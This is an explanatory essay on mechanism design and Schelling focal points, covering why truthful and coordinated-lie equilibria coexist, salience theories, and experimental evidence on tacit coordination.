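# Focal points in multi-stage mechanisms: when truthful play is more plausible than coordinated deception

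## How can the same rules support both honest and deceptive play?

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that studies collective decisions in which the people who hold the relevant information are not the people who decide. For example, a government does not know how much its citizens value a bridge, and an auctioneer does not know what a painting is worth to the bidders. A mechanism is a set of rules under which the informed people send messages, and those messages determine what happens and who gets paid. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) called this the "engineering" side of economics because the theorist starts from the desired outcome and works back to an institution that would produce it.

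Rules that make honesty a sensible choice often make a shared lie just as sensible. If an agent's pay depends on what other agents report, its best choice may be to do what they do, whether they are honest or lying. One argument that truth still has an advantage is that each agent can expect it from the others without any prior agreement. Evaluating this argument requires some terms from game theory.

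### Games and equilibria

A game consists of two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation in which the player might have to choose, so "do whatever the other player just did" is a strategy even though it doesn't specify a particular act in advance. In the stag hunt, the opening example of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters lose sight of each other. Each must either keep hunting a stag, which they can only catch together, or settle for a hare, which one hunter can catch alone. A shared stag is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who waits alone for the stag gets 0.

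A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given what the other players do. If one hunter hunts stag, the other hunter's best response is to hunt stag too, which yields 2 instead of 1. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. The stag hunt has two equilibria that involve no randomising, one in which both hunters hunt stag and one in which both hunt hares.

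When players move in turn, some Nash equilibria rest on plans that nobody would carry out. In *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) describes a game in which two players choose disk sizes, first Smith and then Jones. Both gain if their choices match, and they gain most if both choose Large. Suppose Jones plans to choose Small whatever Smith does. Smith's best response is Small, and these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if Smith chose Large, Jones would do better to choose Large too. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point at which every player knows what has happened so far. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In the only such equilibrium here, Smith chooses Large and Jones's strategy is to match whatever Smith chooses.

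This test is less useful when some players know things that others do not. As Rasmusen points out, the only subgame may then be the whole game. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium addresses this by also specifying what players believe. Each player must act optimally at every point given their beliefs, and must update those beliefs by the rules of probability whenever they see something that the others' strategies make possible. If friends and enemies both send gifts, for instance, a person who receives one learns nothing about the sender, and must decide whether to accept it based on the original odds that the sender is a friend.

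### Mechanisms

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' messages into an outcome and payments. The idea goes back to Leonid Hurwicz. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he defined a mechanism in 1960 as a communication system with a fixed rule that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. Any mechanism creates a game among the agents, and economists predict its results by looking for the game's equilibria.

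In a direct mechanism, each agent reports what they know, such as the most a farmer would pay towards a shared drainage system. The farmer can lie about this amount. In a multi-stage mechanism, agents act in order or over several rounds, and may see some of what happened earlier. Moore and Repullo (1988) proved that multi-stage mechanisms can achieve goals that no single round of messages can, and that they need no more than three stages.

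### Two inspectors

Suppose a designer has to sort goods into six grades but cannot tell the grades apart. Two inspectors can see the true grade of each good, and each knows that the other sees it. They report at the same time, without conferring, and each earns 1 if the reports agree and 0 if they differ.

Truthful reporting by both inspectors is an equilibrium. Suppose the good is grade 4 and the second inspector reports honestly. The first then earns 1 by reporting 4 and nothing by reporting any other grade. The same holds for every grade, and for the second inspector when the first reports honestly.

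But that check relied only on the other inspector reporting 4, whether or not 4 was the right grade. If the second inspector reports grade 1 for every good, the first does best to do the same. If the second raises every grade by one, with a 6 becoming a 1, the first does best to change the grades in the same way.

| True grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report the truth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
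| Both always report grade 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both move the grade one place round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The full list is much longer. A strategy without randomising assigns one of six reports to each of six grades, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 strategies, and every one of them is an equilibrium if both inspectors adopt it. All of these equilibria pay each inspector exactly 1 on every good, which is the most that anyone can earn, so the inspectors have no financial reason to prefer the truthful one. (There are worse-paid equilibria too. If both inspectors roll a die and report the result, they agree one time in six, and neither can do better against a partner who rolls a die.)

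Having the inspectors report in sequence does not help by itself. If the second inspector sees the first one's report before answering, the second's best response is to copy it, whatever it is. The first can foresee this and knows that any report will earn 1. Subgame perfection rules out a second inspector who refuses to match, but it does not rule out matching lies.

The same problem can arise without payment for agreement. Ortner (2015), in *Direct Implementation with Minimally Honest Individuals*, considers a planner who asks a group of agents to announce a fact they all know, and who acts on any answer that more than half of them give. If five agents all announce the truth, none of them can change the result alone, so honesty is an equilibrium. Announcing the same falsehood is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. Ortner concludes that a planner who cannot control which equilibrium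 comes about cannot rely on a mechanism like this.

### What the designer loses

The bad equilibria cause different kinds of damage. In an uninformative equilibrium, the reports do not depend on what the agents know, as when both inspectors always report grade 1. The designer pays the full fee and learns nothing about the good.

In a relabelling equilibrium, all agents swap the meanings of the messages in the same way. The inspectors have 719 such codes to choose from, one of which moves each grade one place round the scale. The reports still carry all the information, because six different grades produce six different reports. A designer who knew this code could move every report back one place and recover the truth, but one who took the reports literally would misgrade every good. If the six grades were equally common, the designer could not detect the code from the reports alone, since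 each number would turn up a sixth of the time either way. A designer who already knew that the inspectors were shifting the scale could find out how far by checking one good by hand. To work out an arbitrary code, the designer would have to check goods of five different grades.

Most of the 46,656 equilibria fall between these extremes. For example, the inspectors might report 1 for the three lowest grades and 6 for the three highest, so the designer would learn only which half of the scale the grade is in.

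In the cases so far, the inspectors have no stake in what the designer does with their reports. When they do, they may lie to serve an outside interest. Suppose a seller secretly pays each inspector a bonus whenever the designer certifies a good above its true grade, which happens only if both inspectors report the same higher grade. The inspectors could then raise every grade by one, except the 6s. Honesty remains an equilibrium because an inspector who exaggerates alone loses the fee for agreement and gets no bonus, but the joint lie now pays more than honesty. A designer who knew about this lie could still recover every grade except the 5s and 6s, which would both be reported as 6s. If the inspectors instead reported every good as a 6, the designer would learn nothing about the grades.

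An outside interest can also remove the honest equilibrium. In Maskin's example, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The right choice is oil in one state of the world and gas in another, and only Alice and Bob know which state holds. The authority asks both of them, follows their answer if they agree, and flips a coin between oil and gas if they don't. Alice prefers gas in both states. Announcing the gas state raises the chance of gas from 0 to one half if Bob announces the oil state, and from one half to 1 if he announces the gas state, so she always announces it. Bob prefers oil in both states, so he always announces the oil state. The authority therefore flips a coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

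The inspectors' case is also unusually simple because both see exactly the same thing. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (Yan, 2025) analyses a version with noisy signals. A company's board asks a senior and a junior analyst whether demand for a product is high or low, and pays each one unit if they agree. Each analyst sees a private signal. Both signals are high with probability 1/3, both are low with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. An analyst who sees a high signal therefore believes with probability 2/3 that the other saw one too. The board wants to invest when both signals are high and to leave the market whenever the senior analyst's signal is low. Yan finds exactly four equilibria in which neither analyst randomises. The pay in the table follows from these probabilities.

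| Equilibrium | Expected pay to each analyst | Firm's action when both saw high | Firm's action when both saw low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2/3 | invest | exit |
| Always report high | 1 | invest | invest |
| Always report low | 1 | exit | exit |
| Always report the opposite | 2/3 | exit | invest |

When signals are noisy, analysts earn more in the uninformative equilibria than by reporting honestly, because ignoring their signals lets them avoid the disagreements that noise causes among honest analysts. Peer scoring, which pays an agent according to how its report relates to another agent's, has to overcome this weakness. Analysts can exploit it without meeting. In a monograph on incentives for several agents, Glover describes this hazard as tacit collusion, in which agents may find an unintended equilibrium appealing and settle on it.

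### One good equilibrium, or only good ones

For a long time, much of mechanism design focused on ensuring that a good equilibrium existed. The main tool was the revelation principle, which holds that honest reporting in some direct mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. To see why, suppose that in an equilibrium of the original mechanism, an agent who knows t sends the message m(t). In the direct mechanism, the agent instead reports t to the designer, who applies the old rules as if the agent had sent m(t). If the agent could gain by reporting some other t′, then sending m(t′) would have been profitable under the old rules, and m(t) would not have been a best response. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the direct mechanism.

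The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that this result does not address the problem of multiple equilibria. The new mechanism may have other equilibria with worse outcomes. Ordinary markets have the same problem. Double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both submit prices, tend to have many equilibria, some with very little trade, according to *Popular information* (2007), the lay account of the same Nobel prize.

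Economists therefore distinguish partial implementation, where at least one of a mechanism's equilibria gives the desired outcome, from full implementation, where every equilibrium does. The inspectors' scheme achieves partial implementation but falls far short of full implementation.

Full implementation is sometimes possible. Maskin solves the energy problem without asking the consumers about the state. Alice picks Top or Bottom, Bob picks Left or Right, and the authority supplies oil for Top and Left, coal for Top and Right, nuclear power for Bottom and Left, and gas for Bottom and Right. Given the two consumers' rankings of the four fuels, the only equilibrium in the first state yields oil and the only one in the second yields gas. This works because Alice and Bob rank the fuels differently in the two states. Maskin proved in 1977 that a mechanism can fully implement a goal in Nash equilibrium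 only if the goal satisfies a condition called monotonicity: if an outcome is right in one state and doesn't fall relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking when the state changes, it must still be right.

The inspectors care only about money, and they value it equally whatever the good's grade. They therefore face the same payoffs when the good is grade 4 as when it is grade 3, so the game has the same equilibria in both cases. This remains true with extra stages, or under any other rules in which payments depend only on messages. To fully implement an outcome that varies with the grade, the designer needs something that ties the inspectors' payoffs to the truth, such as an occasional audit or the inspectors' own dislike of lying.

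The board has more options with Yan's analysts, because the firm also employs people with a stake in its decision. The board can let them propose a different rule, and adopt the proposal only if the proposer could not have gained from it had the analysts been honest. For example, a compliance officer who values the status quo at 2, exit at 0 and investment at −1 could propose keeping the status quo when both analysts report high and investing otherwise. If the analysts are honest, this proposal and the board's own rule are each worth 0 to the officer on average. If the analysts always report high, the board's rule gives the officer −1 and the proposal gives 2. The officer would then make the proposal, so the always-high equilibrium no longer holds. A similar proposal rules out the always-low equilibrium.

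The one equilibrium that nobody inside the firm can break is the relabelling equilibrium, in which both analysts report the opposite of what they saw. It destroys no information and produces each pair of reports exactly as often as honesty does. The officer and the chief executive are therefore indifferent between it and honesty under every possible rule, and the analysts cannot gain from making a proposal either. Yan's remedy is to give the chief executive a hint about the junior analyst's signal that is right more than half the time.

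The general constructions for full implementation have drawn criticism even where they apply. Many of them use an "integer game", in which agents in dispute each name a whole number and whoever names the highest chooses the outcome. Any loser could have won by naming a higher number, so agents who want different outcomes can never all be playing best responses. It is also hard to believe that real agents would reason through such a game. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux call these devices unappealing, and Ortner reports that others find them implausible.

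A designer who cannot have full implementation, or does not trust the devices that deliver it, has to argue which equilibrium the agents will play. An equilibrium works as a prediction only if something leads all the players to expect the same one. The inspectors' payoffs do not do this, since 46,656 different plans give them the same payoff. The argument must rest on facts the payoffs leave out, such as the ordinary meaning of the words "grade 4" or the inspectors' past experience with each other. Thomas Schelling's theory of focal points, options that people expect one another to choose because they stand out, is about such facts.

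## What makes one equilibrium focal?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how people coordinate when they cannot talk to each other. One of his examples, which *Focal points and the power of implicit shared salience* (2025) reproduces, is a couple who lose each other in a department store. Neither can simply predict where the other will go, because the other is trying to make the same prediction. They need a place so obvious that each is sure it is obvious to both. Schelling then gives the reader a map and asks where two parachutists should meet if each has a copy and neither can contact the other.

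Schelling's best-known question was where and when to meet a stranger in New York. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station, although a meeting there was worth no more than a meeting anywhere else. Schelling later told the Richmond Fed in an interview that he had put the question largely to Yale students in the 1950s, when most New England students attended single-sex colleges. Couples often met in New York, where their trains all arrived at Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer, so what counts as a focal point depends on who is choosing.

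Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts how John Harsanyi sought a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. Schelling replied that any theorist's rule would be self-enforcing once everyone accepted it. If so, the rule's success would not show that its mathematics was right.

### Salience

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on Schelling's examples. He argued that people coordinate through expectations about each other, including expectations about what others expect. If Nora expects Ben to expect her at the clock, and knows that he wants to meet her, she can infer that he will go there. So she has a reason to go there too.

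Lewis called an equilibrium salient if it stands out by being unique in some conspicuous respect. It could even be uniquely bad. His explanation starts with a weak tendency to pick, as a last resort, whatever stands out. If Nora expects Ben to have this tendency, she has a good reason to pick the salient option. Ben has a good reason to pick it too if he expects her to expect this of him. These expectations can lead them both to pick it even if neither has the tendency. Precedent works in the same way. A couple who met at the clock yesterday may return there today because it is the one place where they have already managed to meet.

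Later writers distinguished several kinds of salience. Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, traces primary and secondary salience to Lewis, and Schelling salience to Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden. An option has primary salience for a person if it comes to their mind first, and secondary salience if they think it will come to the other person's mind first. It has Schelling salience if it seems the natural choice to someone looking for a way to coordinate.

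Suppose Nora and Ben win a prize if they write down the same day of the year. Nora's birthday is 3 May and Ben's is 9 October. Each knows both dates but thinks of their own first.

| Basis of choice | Nora writes | Ben writes | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary salience | 3 May | 9 October | No |
| Secondary salience | 9 October | 3 May | No |
| Schelling salience | 25 December | 25 December | Yes |

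Nora and Ben can coordinate on Christmas Day because it stands out to both of them. Rasmusen reports that in Mehta and colleagues' experiment, 6% of people named it when matching earned nothing and 44% named it when matching paid. But January 1 also stands out, as the first day of the year. If Nora looks for the most famous date and Ben looks for the first one, they will fail to match. Lewis noted that when options are unique in different ways, people must also roughly agree on which kind of uniqueness matters most.

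### Three explanations of matching

In a pure matching game, the players earn the same prize for matching on any option. Suppose Nora and Ben must each choose one of ten blocks, nine blue and one red. Standard game theory assumes that both are rational and that each knows the other is. These assumptions do not rule out any block, because each block is the best choice for a player who expects the other to choose it, and a rational player could choose any of them. The payoffs do not favour any block either, since swapping two blocks leaves the game unchanged. A theory based only on payoffs would therefore have to treat all ten alike, and the best strategy under it would be to choose at random, which gives a one in ten chance of matching.

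Level-k reasoning breaks the tie by starting with a "level-0" player, who doesn't think strategically and leans towards whatever has primary salience. Suppose this player chooses the red block with probability 0.2 and each blue block with probability about 0.09. A level-1 player expects to face a level-0 player, and so does best to choose red. A level-2 player expects a level-1 player to choose red, and so chooses red as well. The theory predicts that everyone above level 0 will choose red, even though level-0 players favour it only slightly. Cognitive hierarchy theory, in which players expect to meet a mixture of lower levels, gives the same prediction here.

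The prediction depends heavily on how level-0 players choose. If they chose every block equally often, a level-1 player would be indifferent between the blocks. In the birthday example, Nora chooses her own birthday at level 0, Ben's at level 1 and her own again at level 2. Ben's choices alternate in the same way, so the two never match if they reason at the same level. They match if she is at level 1 and he is at level 0, because both write Ben's birthday, 9 October. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which classifies the reasoning of language models in coordination games, uses "higher-order salience" for choices that anticipate another player's use of secondary salience.

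Michael Bacharach's theory of variable frames looks at how players describe their options. A frame is the set of concepts a player uses. Suppose two players each try to pick the same block as the other from nine blue blocks and one red one. A player who doesn't notice colour can only "pick a block", but one who does can also "pick the red one" or "pick a blue one". If both players follow the same description, they match with probability 1/10 for any block, 1/9 for a blue one and 1 for the red one. When both notice colour, picking the red block is therefore the best equilibrium, and the theory predicts that they will choose it.

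The prediction depends on what people notice. Suppose instead that three blocks are red and seven are blue, and that one of the blue blocks has a faint wavy grain. If everyone who notices the grain picks that block, each of them matches with a probability equal to the share of people who notice it. If everyone picks a red block, they match one time in three. Picking the wavy block is therefore better if three-quarters of people notice the grain, but not if only a tenth do. An option must be easy to notice as well as rare.

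Describing the game differently doesn't fully explain the choice, however. With nine blue blocks and one red one, Ben would still do best to pick a blue block if he expected Nora to pick a blue one. According to Bacharach and Sugden, team reasoning leads both players to the better equilibrium. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what I expect the other person to do?" They work out which plan would be best if everyone followed it, and then do their own part. In the block game, the best plan is "take the red one", so each player takes the red block. In Sugden's version, people have reason to do their part only if they are assured that the others are reasoning the same way. Bacharach put more weight on whether people see themselves as members of a group.

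Level-k and team reasoning can make different predictions. Suppose two people must match on champagne, red wine, white wine or tap water, and most people think of champagne first. Level-k reasoning predicts champagne. Team reasoners might choose tap water because it is the only drink that isn't wine. But they might also follow the rule "choose the most popular drink", which selects champagne, so team reasoning needs a separate account of which rule people will find. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one that strongly supported team reasoning and one that supported cognitive hierarchy theory. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) tests team reasoning against a simpler idea, that players choose the best response to someone who picks at random. This idea makes no prediction in a pure matching game, but it does when some options pay more than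 others.

### The best-paid equilibrium and the safest one

Myerson describes a game in which two players each decide whether to be friendly or aggressive. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 is friendly | Player 2 is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is friendly** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Player 1 is aggressive** | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria. Mutual friendliness is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium does. Here it gives each player 50 instead of 20.

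Risk dominance measures how safe an equilibrium is when players are unsure of each other. In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant choice is the one that earns more on average against someone who is equally likely to choose either. Friendliness earns 25, the average of 50 and 0, while aggression earns 30, the average of 40 and 20. Mutual aggression is therefore risk-dominant, although both players would prefer mutual friendliness. More generally, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten compared what each player loses by being the only one to deviate from each equilibrium. A player loses 10 by deviating from mutual friendliness and 20 by deviating from mutual aggression. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 100 for friendliness and 400 for aggression, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

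A third measure is how confident players must be in each other to play an equilibrium. In a p-dominant equilibrium, each player's action is best whenever that player expects the others to play their parts with probability at least p. If player 2 is friendly with probability q, player 1 earns 50q from friendliness and 40q + 20(1 − q) from aggression. Friendliness is at least as good when q is 2/3 or more. Mutual friendliness is therefore 2/3-dominant and mutual aggression is 1/3-dominant, so aggression requires less confidence in what the other player will do.

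Lewis had made much the same point in 1969. In one of his examples, an action earns 3 if the other player cooperates and −26 if they don't, while the alternative earns 0 if they cooperate and 1 if they don't. A player needs to be more than 90% confident that the other will cooperate to take the risk. Lewis treated the required confidence as a measure of how hard an equilibrium is to reach.

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect when these measures conflict. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that rational people who see the situation in the same way should choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them, if there is exactly one. Team reasoning leads to the same choice. Harsanyi and Selten also gave priority to payoff dominance in 1988, but Harsanyi later came to favour risk dominance. Rasmusen describes two lines of work that support the risk-dominant equilibrium. It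 tends to emerge in models where successful strategies spread through a population, and it can become the only equilibrium when players are slightly uncertain about which game they are playing.

Myerson objects to assuming that people always find the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. He imagines two islands whose inhabitants play the friendliness game every day. On one island everybody expects friendliness, and on the other everybody expects aggression. The second island is poorer, but an inhabitant who was friendly alone would earn 0 instead of 20, so the islanders can escape only if everyone's expectations change.

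Repetition can make it easier to escape a bad equilibrium. In Rasmusen's model, two players choose a number from 0 to 100 in each of 20 rounds, and each earns that number if they match. Suppose they are stuck at 5, and each loses 500 if they don't match. There is a tiny chance that a player can choose only one particular number. If player 1 switches to 100, player 2 concludes that player 1 can choose only 100, and so chooses 100 from the next round. Player 1 loses 500 once and then earns 100 in each of 19 rounds, for a total of 1,400 instead of 100. This works less well in larger groups, where one player's switch may not be enough to make the others follow. It also doesn't favour honesty in itself, because the same reasoning could lead two players to a joint lie if that gave the highest payoffs.

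### Two meanings of "focal"

Schelling's focal points stand out in a way people can recognise. An option has label salience when it stands out because of its name or description rather than its payoff. But many papers on eliciting information call an equilibrium focal simply because it gives the highest payoffs. Rasmusen likewise calls matching on 100 a focal point because everyone does better in it than in any other equilibrium.

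He notes the difficulty himself. If three equilibria have payoffs of 1, 2 and 100, the one with 100 is both the best and the most distinctive, but if the payoffs are 1, 99 and 100, the most distinctive may be the one with 1. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) separates distinctiveness from payoffs, following Schelling in treating focal points as outcomes that stand out for reasons beyond the payoffs. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) combines the two in a model where players lean towards a focal group of strategies, which may include a strategy because it is morally appealing, because it is easy to notice or because its payoffs are eye-catching.

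An equilibrium can be focal because it pays best or because it stands out, and in a mechanism these can be different equilibria. The two inspectors' matching plans all pay the same and are all 1/2-dominant, so neither payoffs nor risk can single out the truth, though the salience of the labels might. For Yan's two analysts, the uninformative equilibria pay best, even if honesty is the more obvious way to answer the question. A designer can make truth payoff-dominant by changing the payments, but that doesn't show that truth stands out to the people who must choose it.

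### Institutions as focal equilibria

Focal points can also explain why people follow social rules. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* describes a group of strangers with name tags who must each write down one player's name. If they all write the same name, that player gets $200 and everyone else gets $100. Before they write, someone places a crown on one player's head. The crown doesn't change the payoffs, but it may lead everyone to write that player's name. In a culture whose leaders carry a staff, a staff might work better. But if each player instead earned $100 every time anyone wrote their own name, everyone would write their own name and ignore the crown, because a focal point can only help people choose among equilibria, not make them act against their own interests.

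Myerson uses the same idea to explain justice among selfish people. Suppose a taxi passenger drops the $20 fare on the ground between herself and the driver. Each can claim the money or leave. A lone claimant gets it, but if both claim it, they fight and each loses $1. In one equilibrium only the driver claims the money, and in another only the passenger does. The payoffs would be the same if a pedestrian had dropped $20 in front of a driver who had never given her a ride. Yet people expect the driver to take the fare and the pedestrian to keep her money. Their shared idea of what each person is owed leads them to a different equilibrium in each case, even if nobody cares about justice for its own sake. Without such an idea, the two might settle into the equilibrium in which each claims the money with probability 20/21 and expects to gain nothing on average. Myerson treats truth as another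 standard that can coordinate people in this way.

Political authority can work similarly. If everyone expects others to obey a leader's decisions about who owns what, each person does best to obey too. In his 2009 article, Myerson extends this to the rules of institutions, drawing on Leonid Hurwicz's idea that every institution sits inside a larger "true game". A chess player could grab the opponent's king, but doing so would damage their reputation outside the match. Similarly, a mechanism's rules may list only six possible reports, but in the larger game a seller can still offer the inspectors a secret bonus.

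### Implausible equilibria

Some theorists have tried to identify which equilibria of a mechanism a designer can safely ignore. Chatterji, Kunimoto and Ramos (2022), in *Compellingness in Nash Implementation*, focus on equilibria in which agents randomise. They call such an equilibrium "uncompelling" if every agent strictly prefers the outcome the designer intended.

The starting point is an example by Matthew Jackson in which the bad equilibrium is hard to dismiss. Two agents know the state of the world, and in one state the designer wants outcome c. In that state, Jackson's mechanism has only one equilibrium in which the agents don't randomise, and it produces c. But in another equilibrium, each agent chooses between two messages with equal probability. This produces outcome a half the time and outcome b the other half, and both agents prefer either outcome to c. It would be odd to assume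 that they will play the equilibrium that is worse for both. Jackson proved that, in this example, every finite mechanism that achieves the designer's goal when agents don't randomise has the same flaw.

Chatterji and colleagues solve this problem for cases where both agents strictly prefer c to a fourth outcome, d. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to k. If both name k, they get c. If both name the same smaller number, they get a. They get b if agent 2's number is one higher than agent 1's, counting 0 as the number after k − 1, and d in all other cases. Suppose k is 100 and both agents choose at random from 0 to 99. Outcomes a and b each occur 1% of the time, and d occurs the remaining 98%. With a large enough k, both agents would rather have c for certain, so the random equilibrium still exists but is uncompelling.

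This test relies on payoffs, so it has the same weakness as payoff dominance. Mutual aggression on Myerson's poorer island is worse for everyone than friendliness, but the islanders may still be stuck with it. The test also wouldn't help much with the two inspectors. It would rule out the equilibrium in which they report die rolls, but not the coordinated misreports, which yield payoffs as high as truthful reports do.

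Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, offers a different test but defines it only roughly, through an example. In the example, every agent privately chooses YES or NO in each of several rounds. An agent earns 1 in a round by choosing YES if at least one other agent has chosen YES in that round or an earlier one. Otherwise the agent earns 0. Choosing YES can never hurt, but everyone choosing NO in every round is still an equilibrium, because an agent who expects no one else to choose YES gains nothing by choosing it.

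Csóka calls the all-NO equilibrium "unconvincing". It becomes even harder to believe with more rounds, because an agent who chooses YES early would want the others to know. Once they knew, they could earn 1 in every later round by choosing YES too. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not rule out all-NO, because it places little restriction on what agents believe after an event they thought impossible. An agent who glimpses another choosing YES may conclude that they were mistaken about what they saw. If every choice were perfectly visible, agents could not draw this conclusion, and subgame perfection would rule out NO after an earlier YES. Csóka argues that all-NO would remain fairly unconvincing even if choosing YES had a tiny cost.

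A truthful equilibrium can also be unconvincing. Csóka's main target is a multi-stage mechanism by Susan Athey and Ilya Segal, in which agents repeatedly report their private information and receive payments based on how their reports affect others. In one example with three agents, two of them report twice on how likely they are to benefit greatly from a project. Raising a report costs an agent money in proportion to the other's previous report, so after one reports zero, the other can raise their report for free. The two earn 1 each on average if they tell the truth. If both report zero in the first round and certainty in the second, they earn 2.75 each, largely at the third agent's expense. They need no prior agreement, because once one starts to exaggerate this way, the other gains by joining in.

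## How well do focal points guide real choices?

People who cannot communicate give matching answers far more often than chance would suggest, as long as they don't mind which answer they match on. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) put the same open-ended questions to two groups. The 88 people in the first group could answer however they liked. The 90 people in the second group each tried to give the same answer as an anonymous partner in the room. The table draws on the most common answers to four questions, as listed in *Common salience* (Geurts, 2015).

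| Name any... | Top answer when free | Top answer when matching | Chance that two people agree when free | Chance when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) | 16% | 46% |
| Year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) | 2% | 38% |
| Colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) | 27% | 42% |
| Positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) | 3% | 20% |

The last two columns count only agreement on the listed answers, so the true rates are slightly higher.

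Trying to match changed which answers were popular. Someone who predicted what others would freely write, and copied it, would have written 7. Only 14% of the people trying to match wrote 7, while 40% wrote 1, which fewer than 5% had chosen freely. The number 1 stands out because it is the first positive number, which anyone looking for a number to match on can see. This looks more like Schelling salience than secondary salience, although some players may have misjudged what others would freely write. According to the review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, later researchers have widely replicated and extended these results.

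### Do people predict each other or look for a rule?

Bardsley and colleagues designed their two experiments to distinguish these possibilities. Around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham answered 14 multiple-choice questions in each city under three instructions. Under "pick", they chose an option for themselves; under "guess", they guessed what another participant would choose; and under "coordinate", they tried to choose the same option as a partner. If people coordinate by predicting each other's inclinations, their answers under "coordinate" should resemble their guesses. If they look for a rule that would work for both players, they may settle on an option that few people would pick or guess.

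One way to measure agreement is to multiply the chance that two randomly chosen people give the same answer by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and a unanimous choice among five options scores 5. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* reports average human scores of 1.12 for "pick", 1.27 for "guess" and 1.85 for "coordinate" in Amsterdam, and 1.20, 1.98 and 2.18 in Nottingham.

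Most of the rise in Nottingham came when people started guessing, which is consistent with cognitive hierarchy theory. In Amsterdam, most of it came only when they tried to coordinate, which fits team reasoning better. People in Amsterdam also tended to pick and guess options at one extreme of the list, but when coordinating they moved towards the one option that lacked a feature the others shared.

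In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) studied what makes people reason as a team. Their games have three equilibria, two of which are interchangeable. Suppose matching on either of two identical options pays each player 10, while matching on a third pays 9. Players who go for 10 have to guess which of the two options their partner will choose, so they match half the time and earn 5 on average. Team reasoners therefore choose the 9. A level-1 player who expects the partner to choose at random picks one of the 10s instead. Faillo and colleagues found that people were less inclined to reason as a team when the team's best choice paid everyone less than the alternatives, as in this example, and more inclined to when it gave the players more equal payoffs.

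### What happens when payoffs differ slightly?

In all of Mehta's questions, the players cared only about matching. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that, across their experiments, salient labels often produced coordination when payoffs were equal, but miscoordination was common when players disagreed even slightly about where they would rather match. In one game, they asked people to imagine being paired with a University of Chicago student. Each player had to go to either the Sears Tower, a famous skyscraper, or the less famous AT&T Building. Both buildings paid the same in one version, and the payoffs were asymmetric in another.

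This effect is surprisingly large for such a small conflict of interest. Suppose meeting at the Sears Tower pays one player $101 and the other $100, and meeting at the AT&T Building reverses these amounts. A player who holds out for the better-paying building could gain $1 but risks losing $100. Both players would still do better meeting at the famous Sears Tower than missing each other.

Level-k reasoning offers an explanation. When the payoffs are equal, a level-0 player can use only the label to choose, but when they differ, the player may lean towards the building that pays them more. A level-1 player expects this and goes to the partner's favourite building, so two level-1 players miss each other. A level-2 player expects the partner to reason like a level-1 player and goes to their own favourite, so two level-2 players also miss each other. The players meet if one is at level 1 and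 the other at level 2. Crawford and colleagues also found that the pattern of failures changed with the size of the payoff difference, in ways that pointed towards this kind of theory.

Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes led more people to coordinate on the salient label when payoffs were symmetric, but made no difference when payoffs were asymmetric. In the asymmetric games, coordination rates stayed close to the predictions of both Crawford and colleagues' level-k model and the equilibrium in which players randomise. In that equilibrium, players in the $101 example meet just under half the time, about as often as if they each tossed a coin. If the two payoffs were $200 and $100, they would meet 44% of the time.

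Asymmetric payoffs can involve both inequality between the players and disagreement about where to match, but inequality can occur without disagreement. If one player earns 10 and the other earns 5 wherever they match, neither has a reason to prefer one meeting place. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separated the two effects experimentally and found that payoff inequality did not stop people from using labels to coordinate. This suggests that disagreement is what makes coordination difficult in the skyscraper game, so a designer could probably pay one agent more than another without weakening a focal point.

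### Bargaining without talking

Labels guide choices better when people see the task as dividing things between them. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, had players propose which objects each of them would take from a shared stock. In some games, cues linked particular objects to particular players without affecting the payoffs. These cues were powerful focal points and helped players avoid wasting the surplus even when their interests conflicted.

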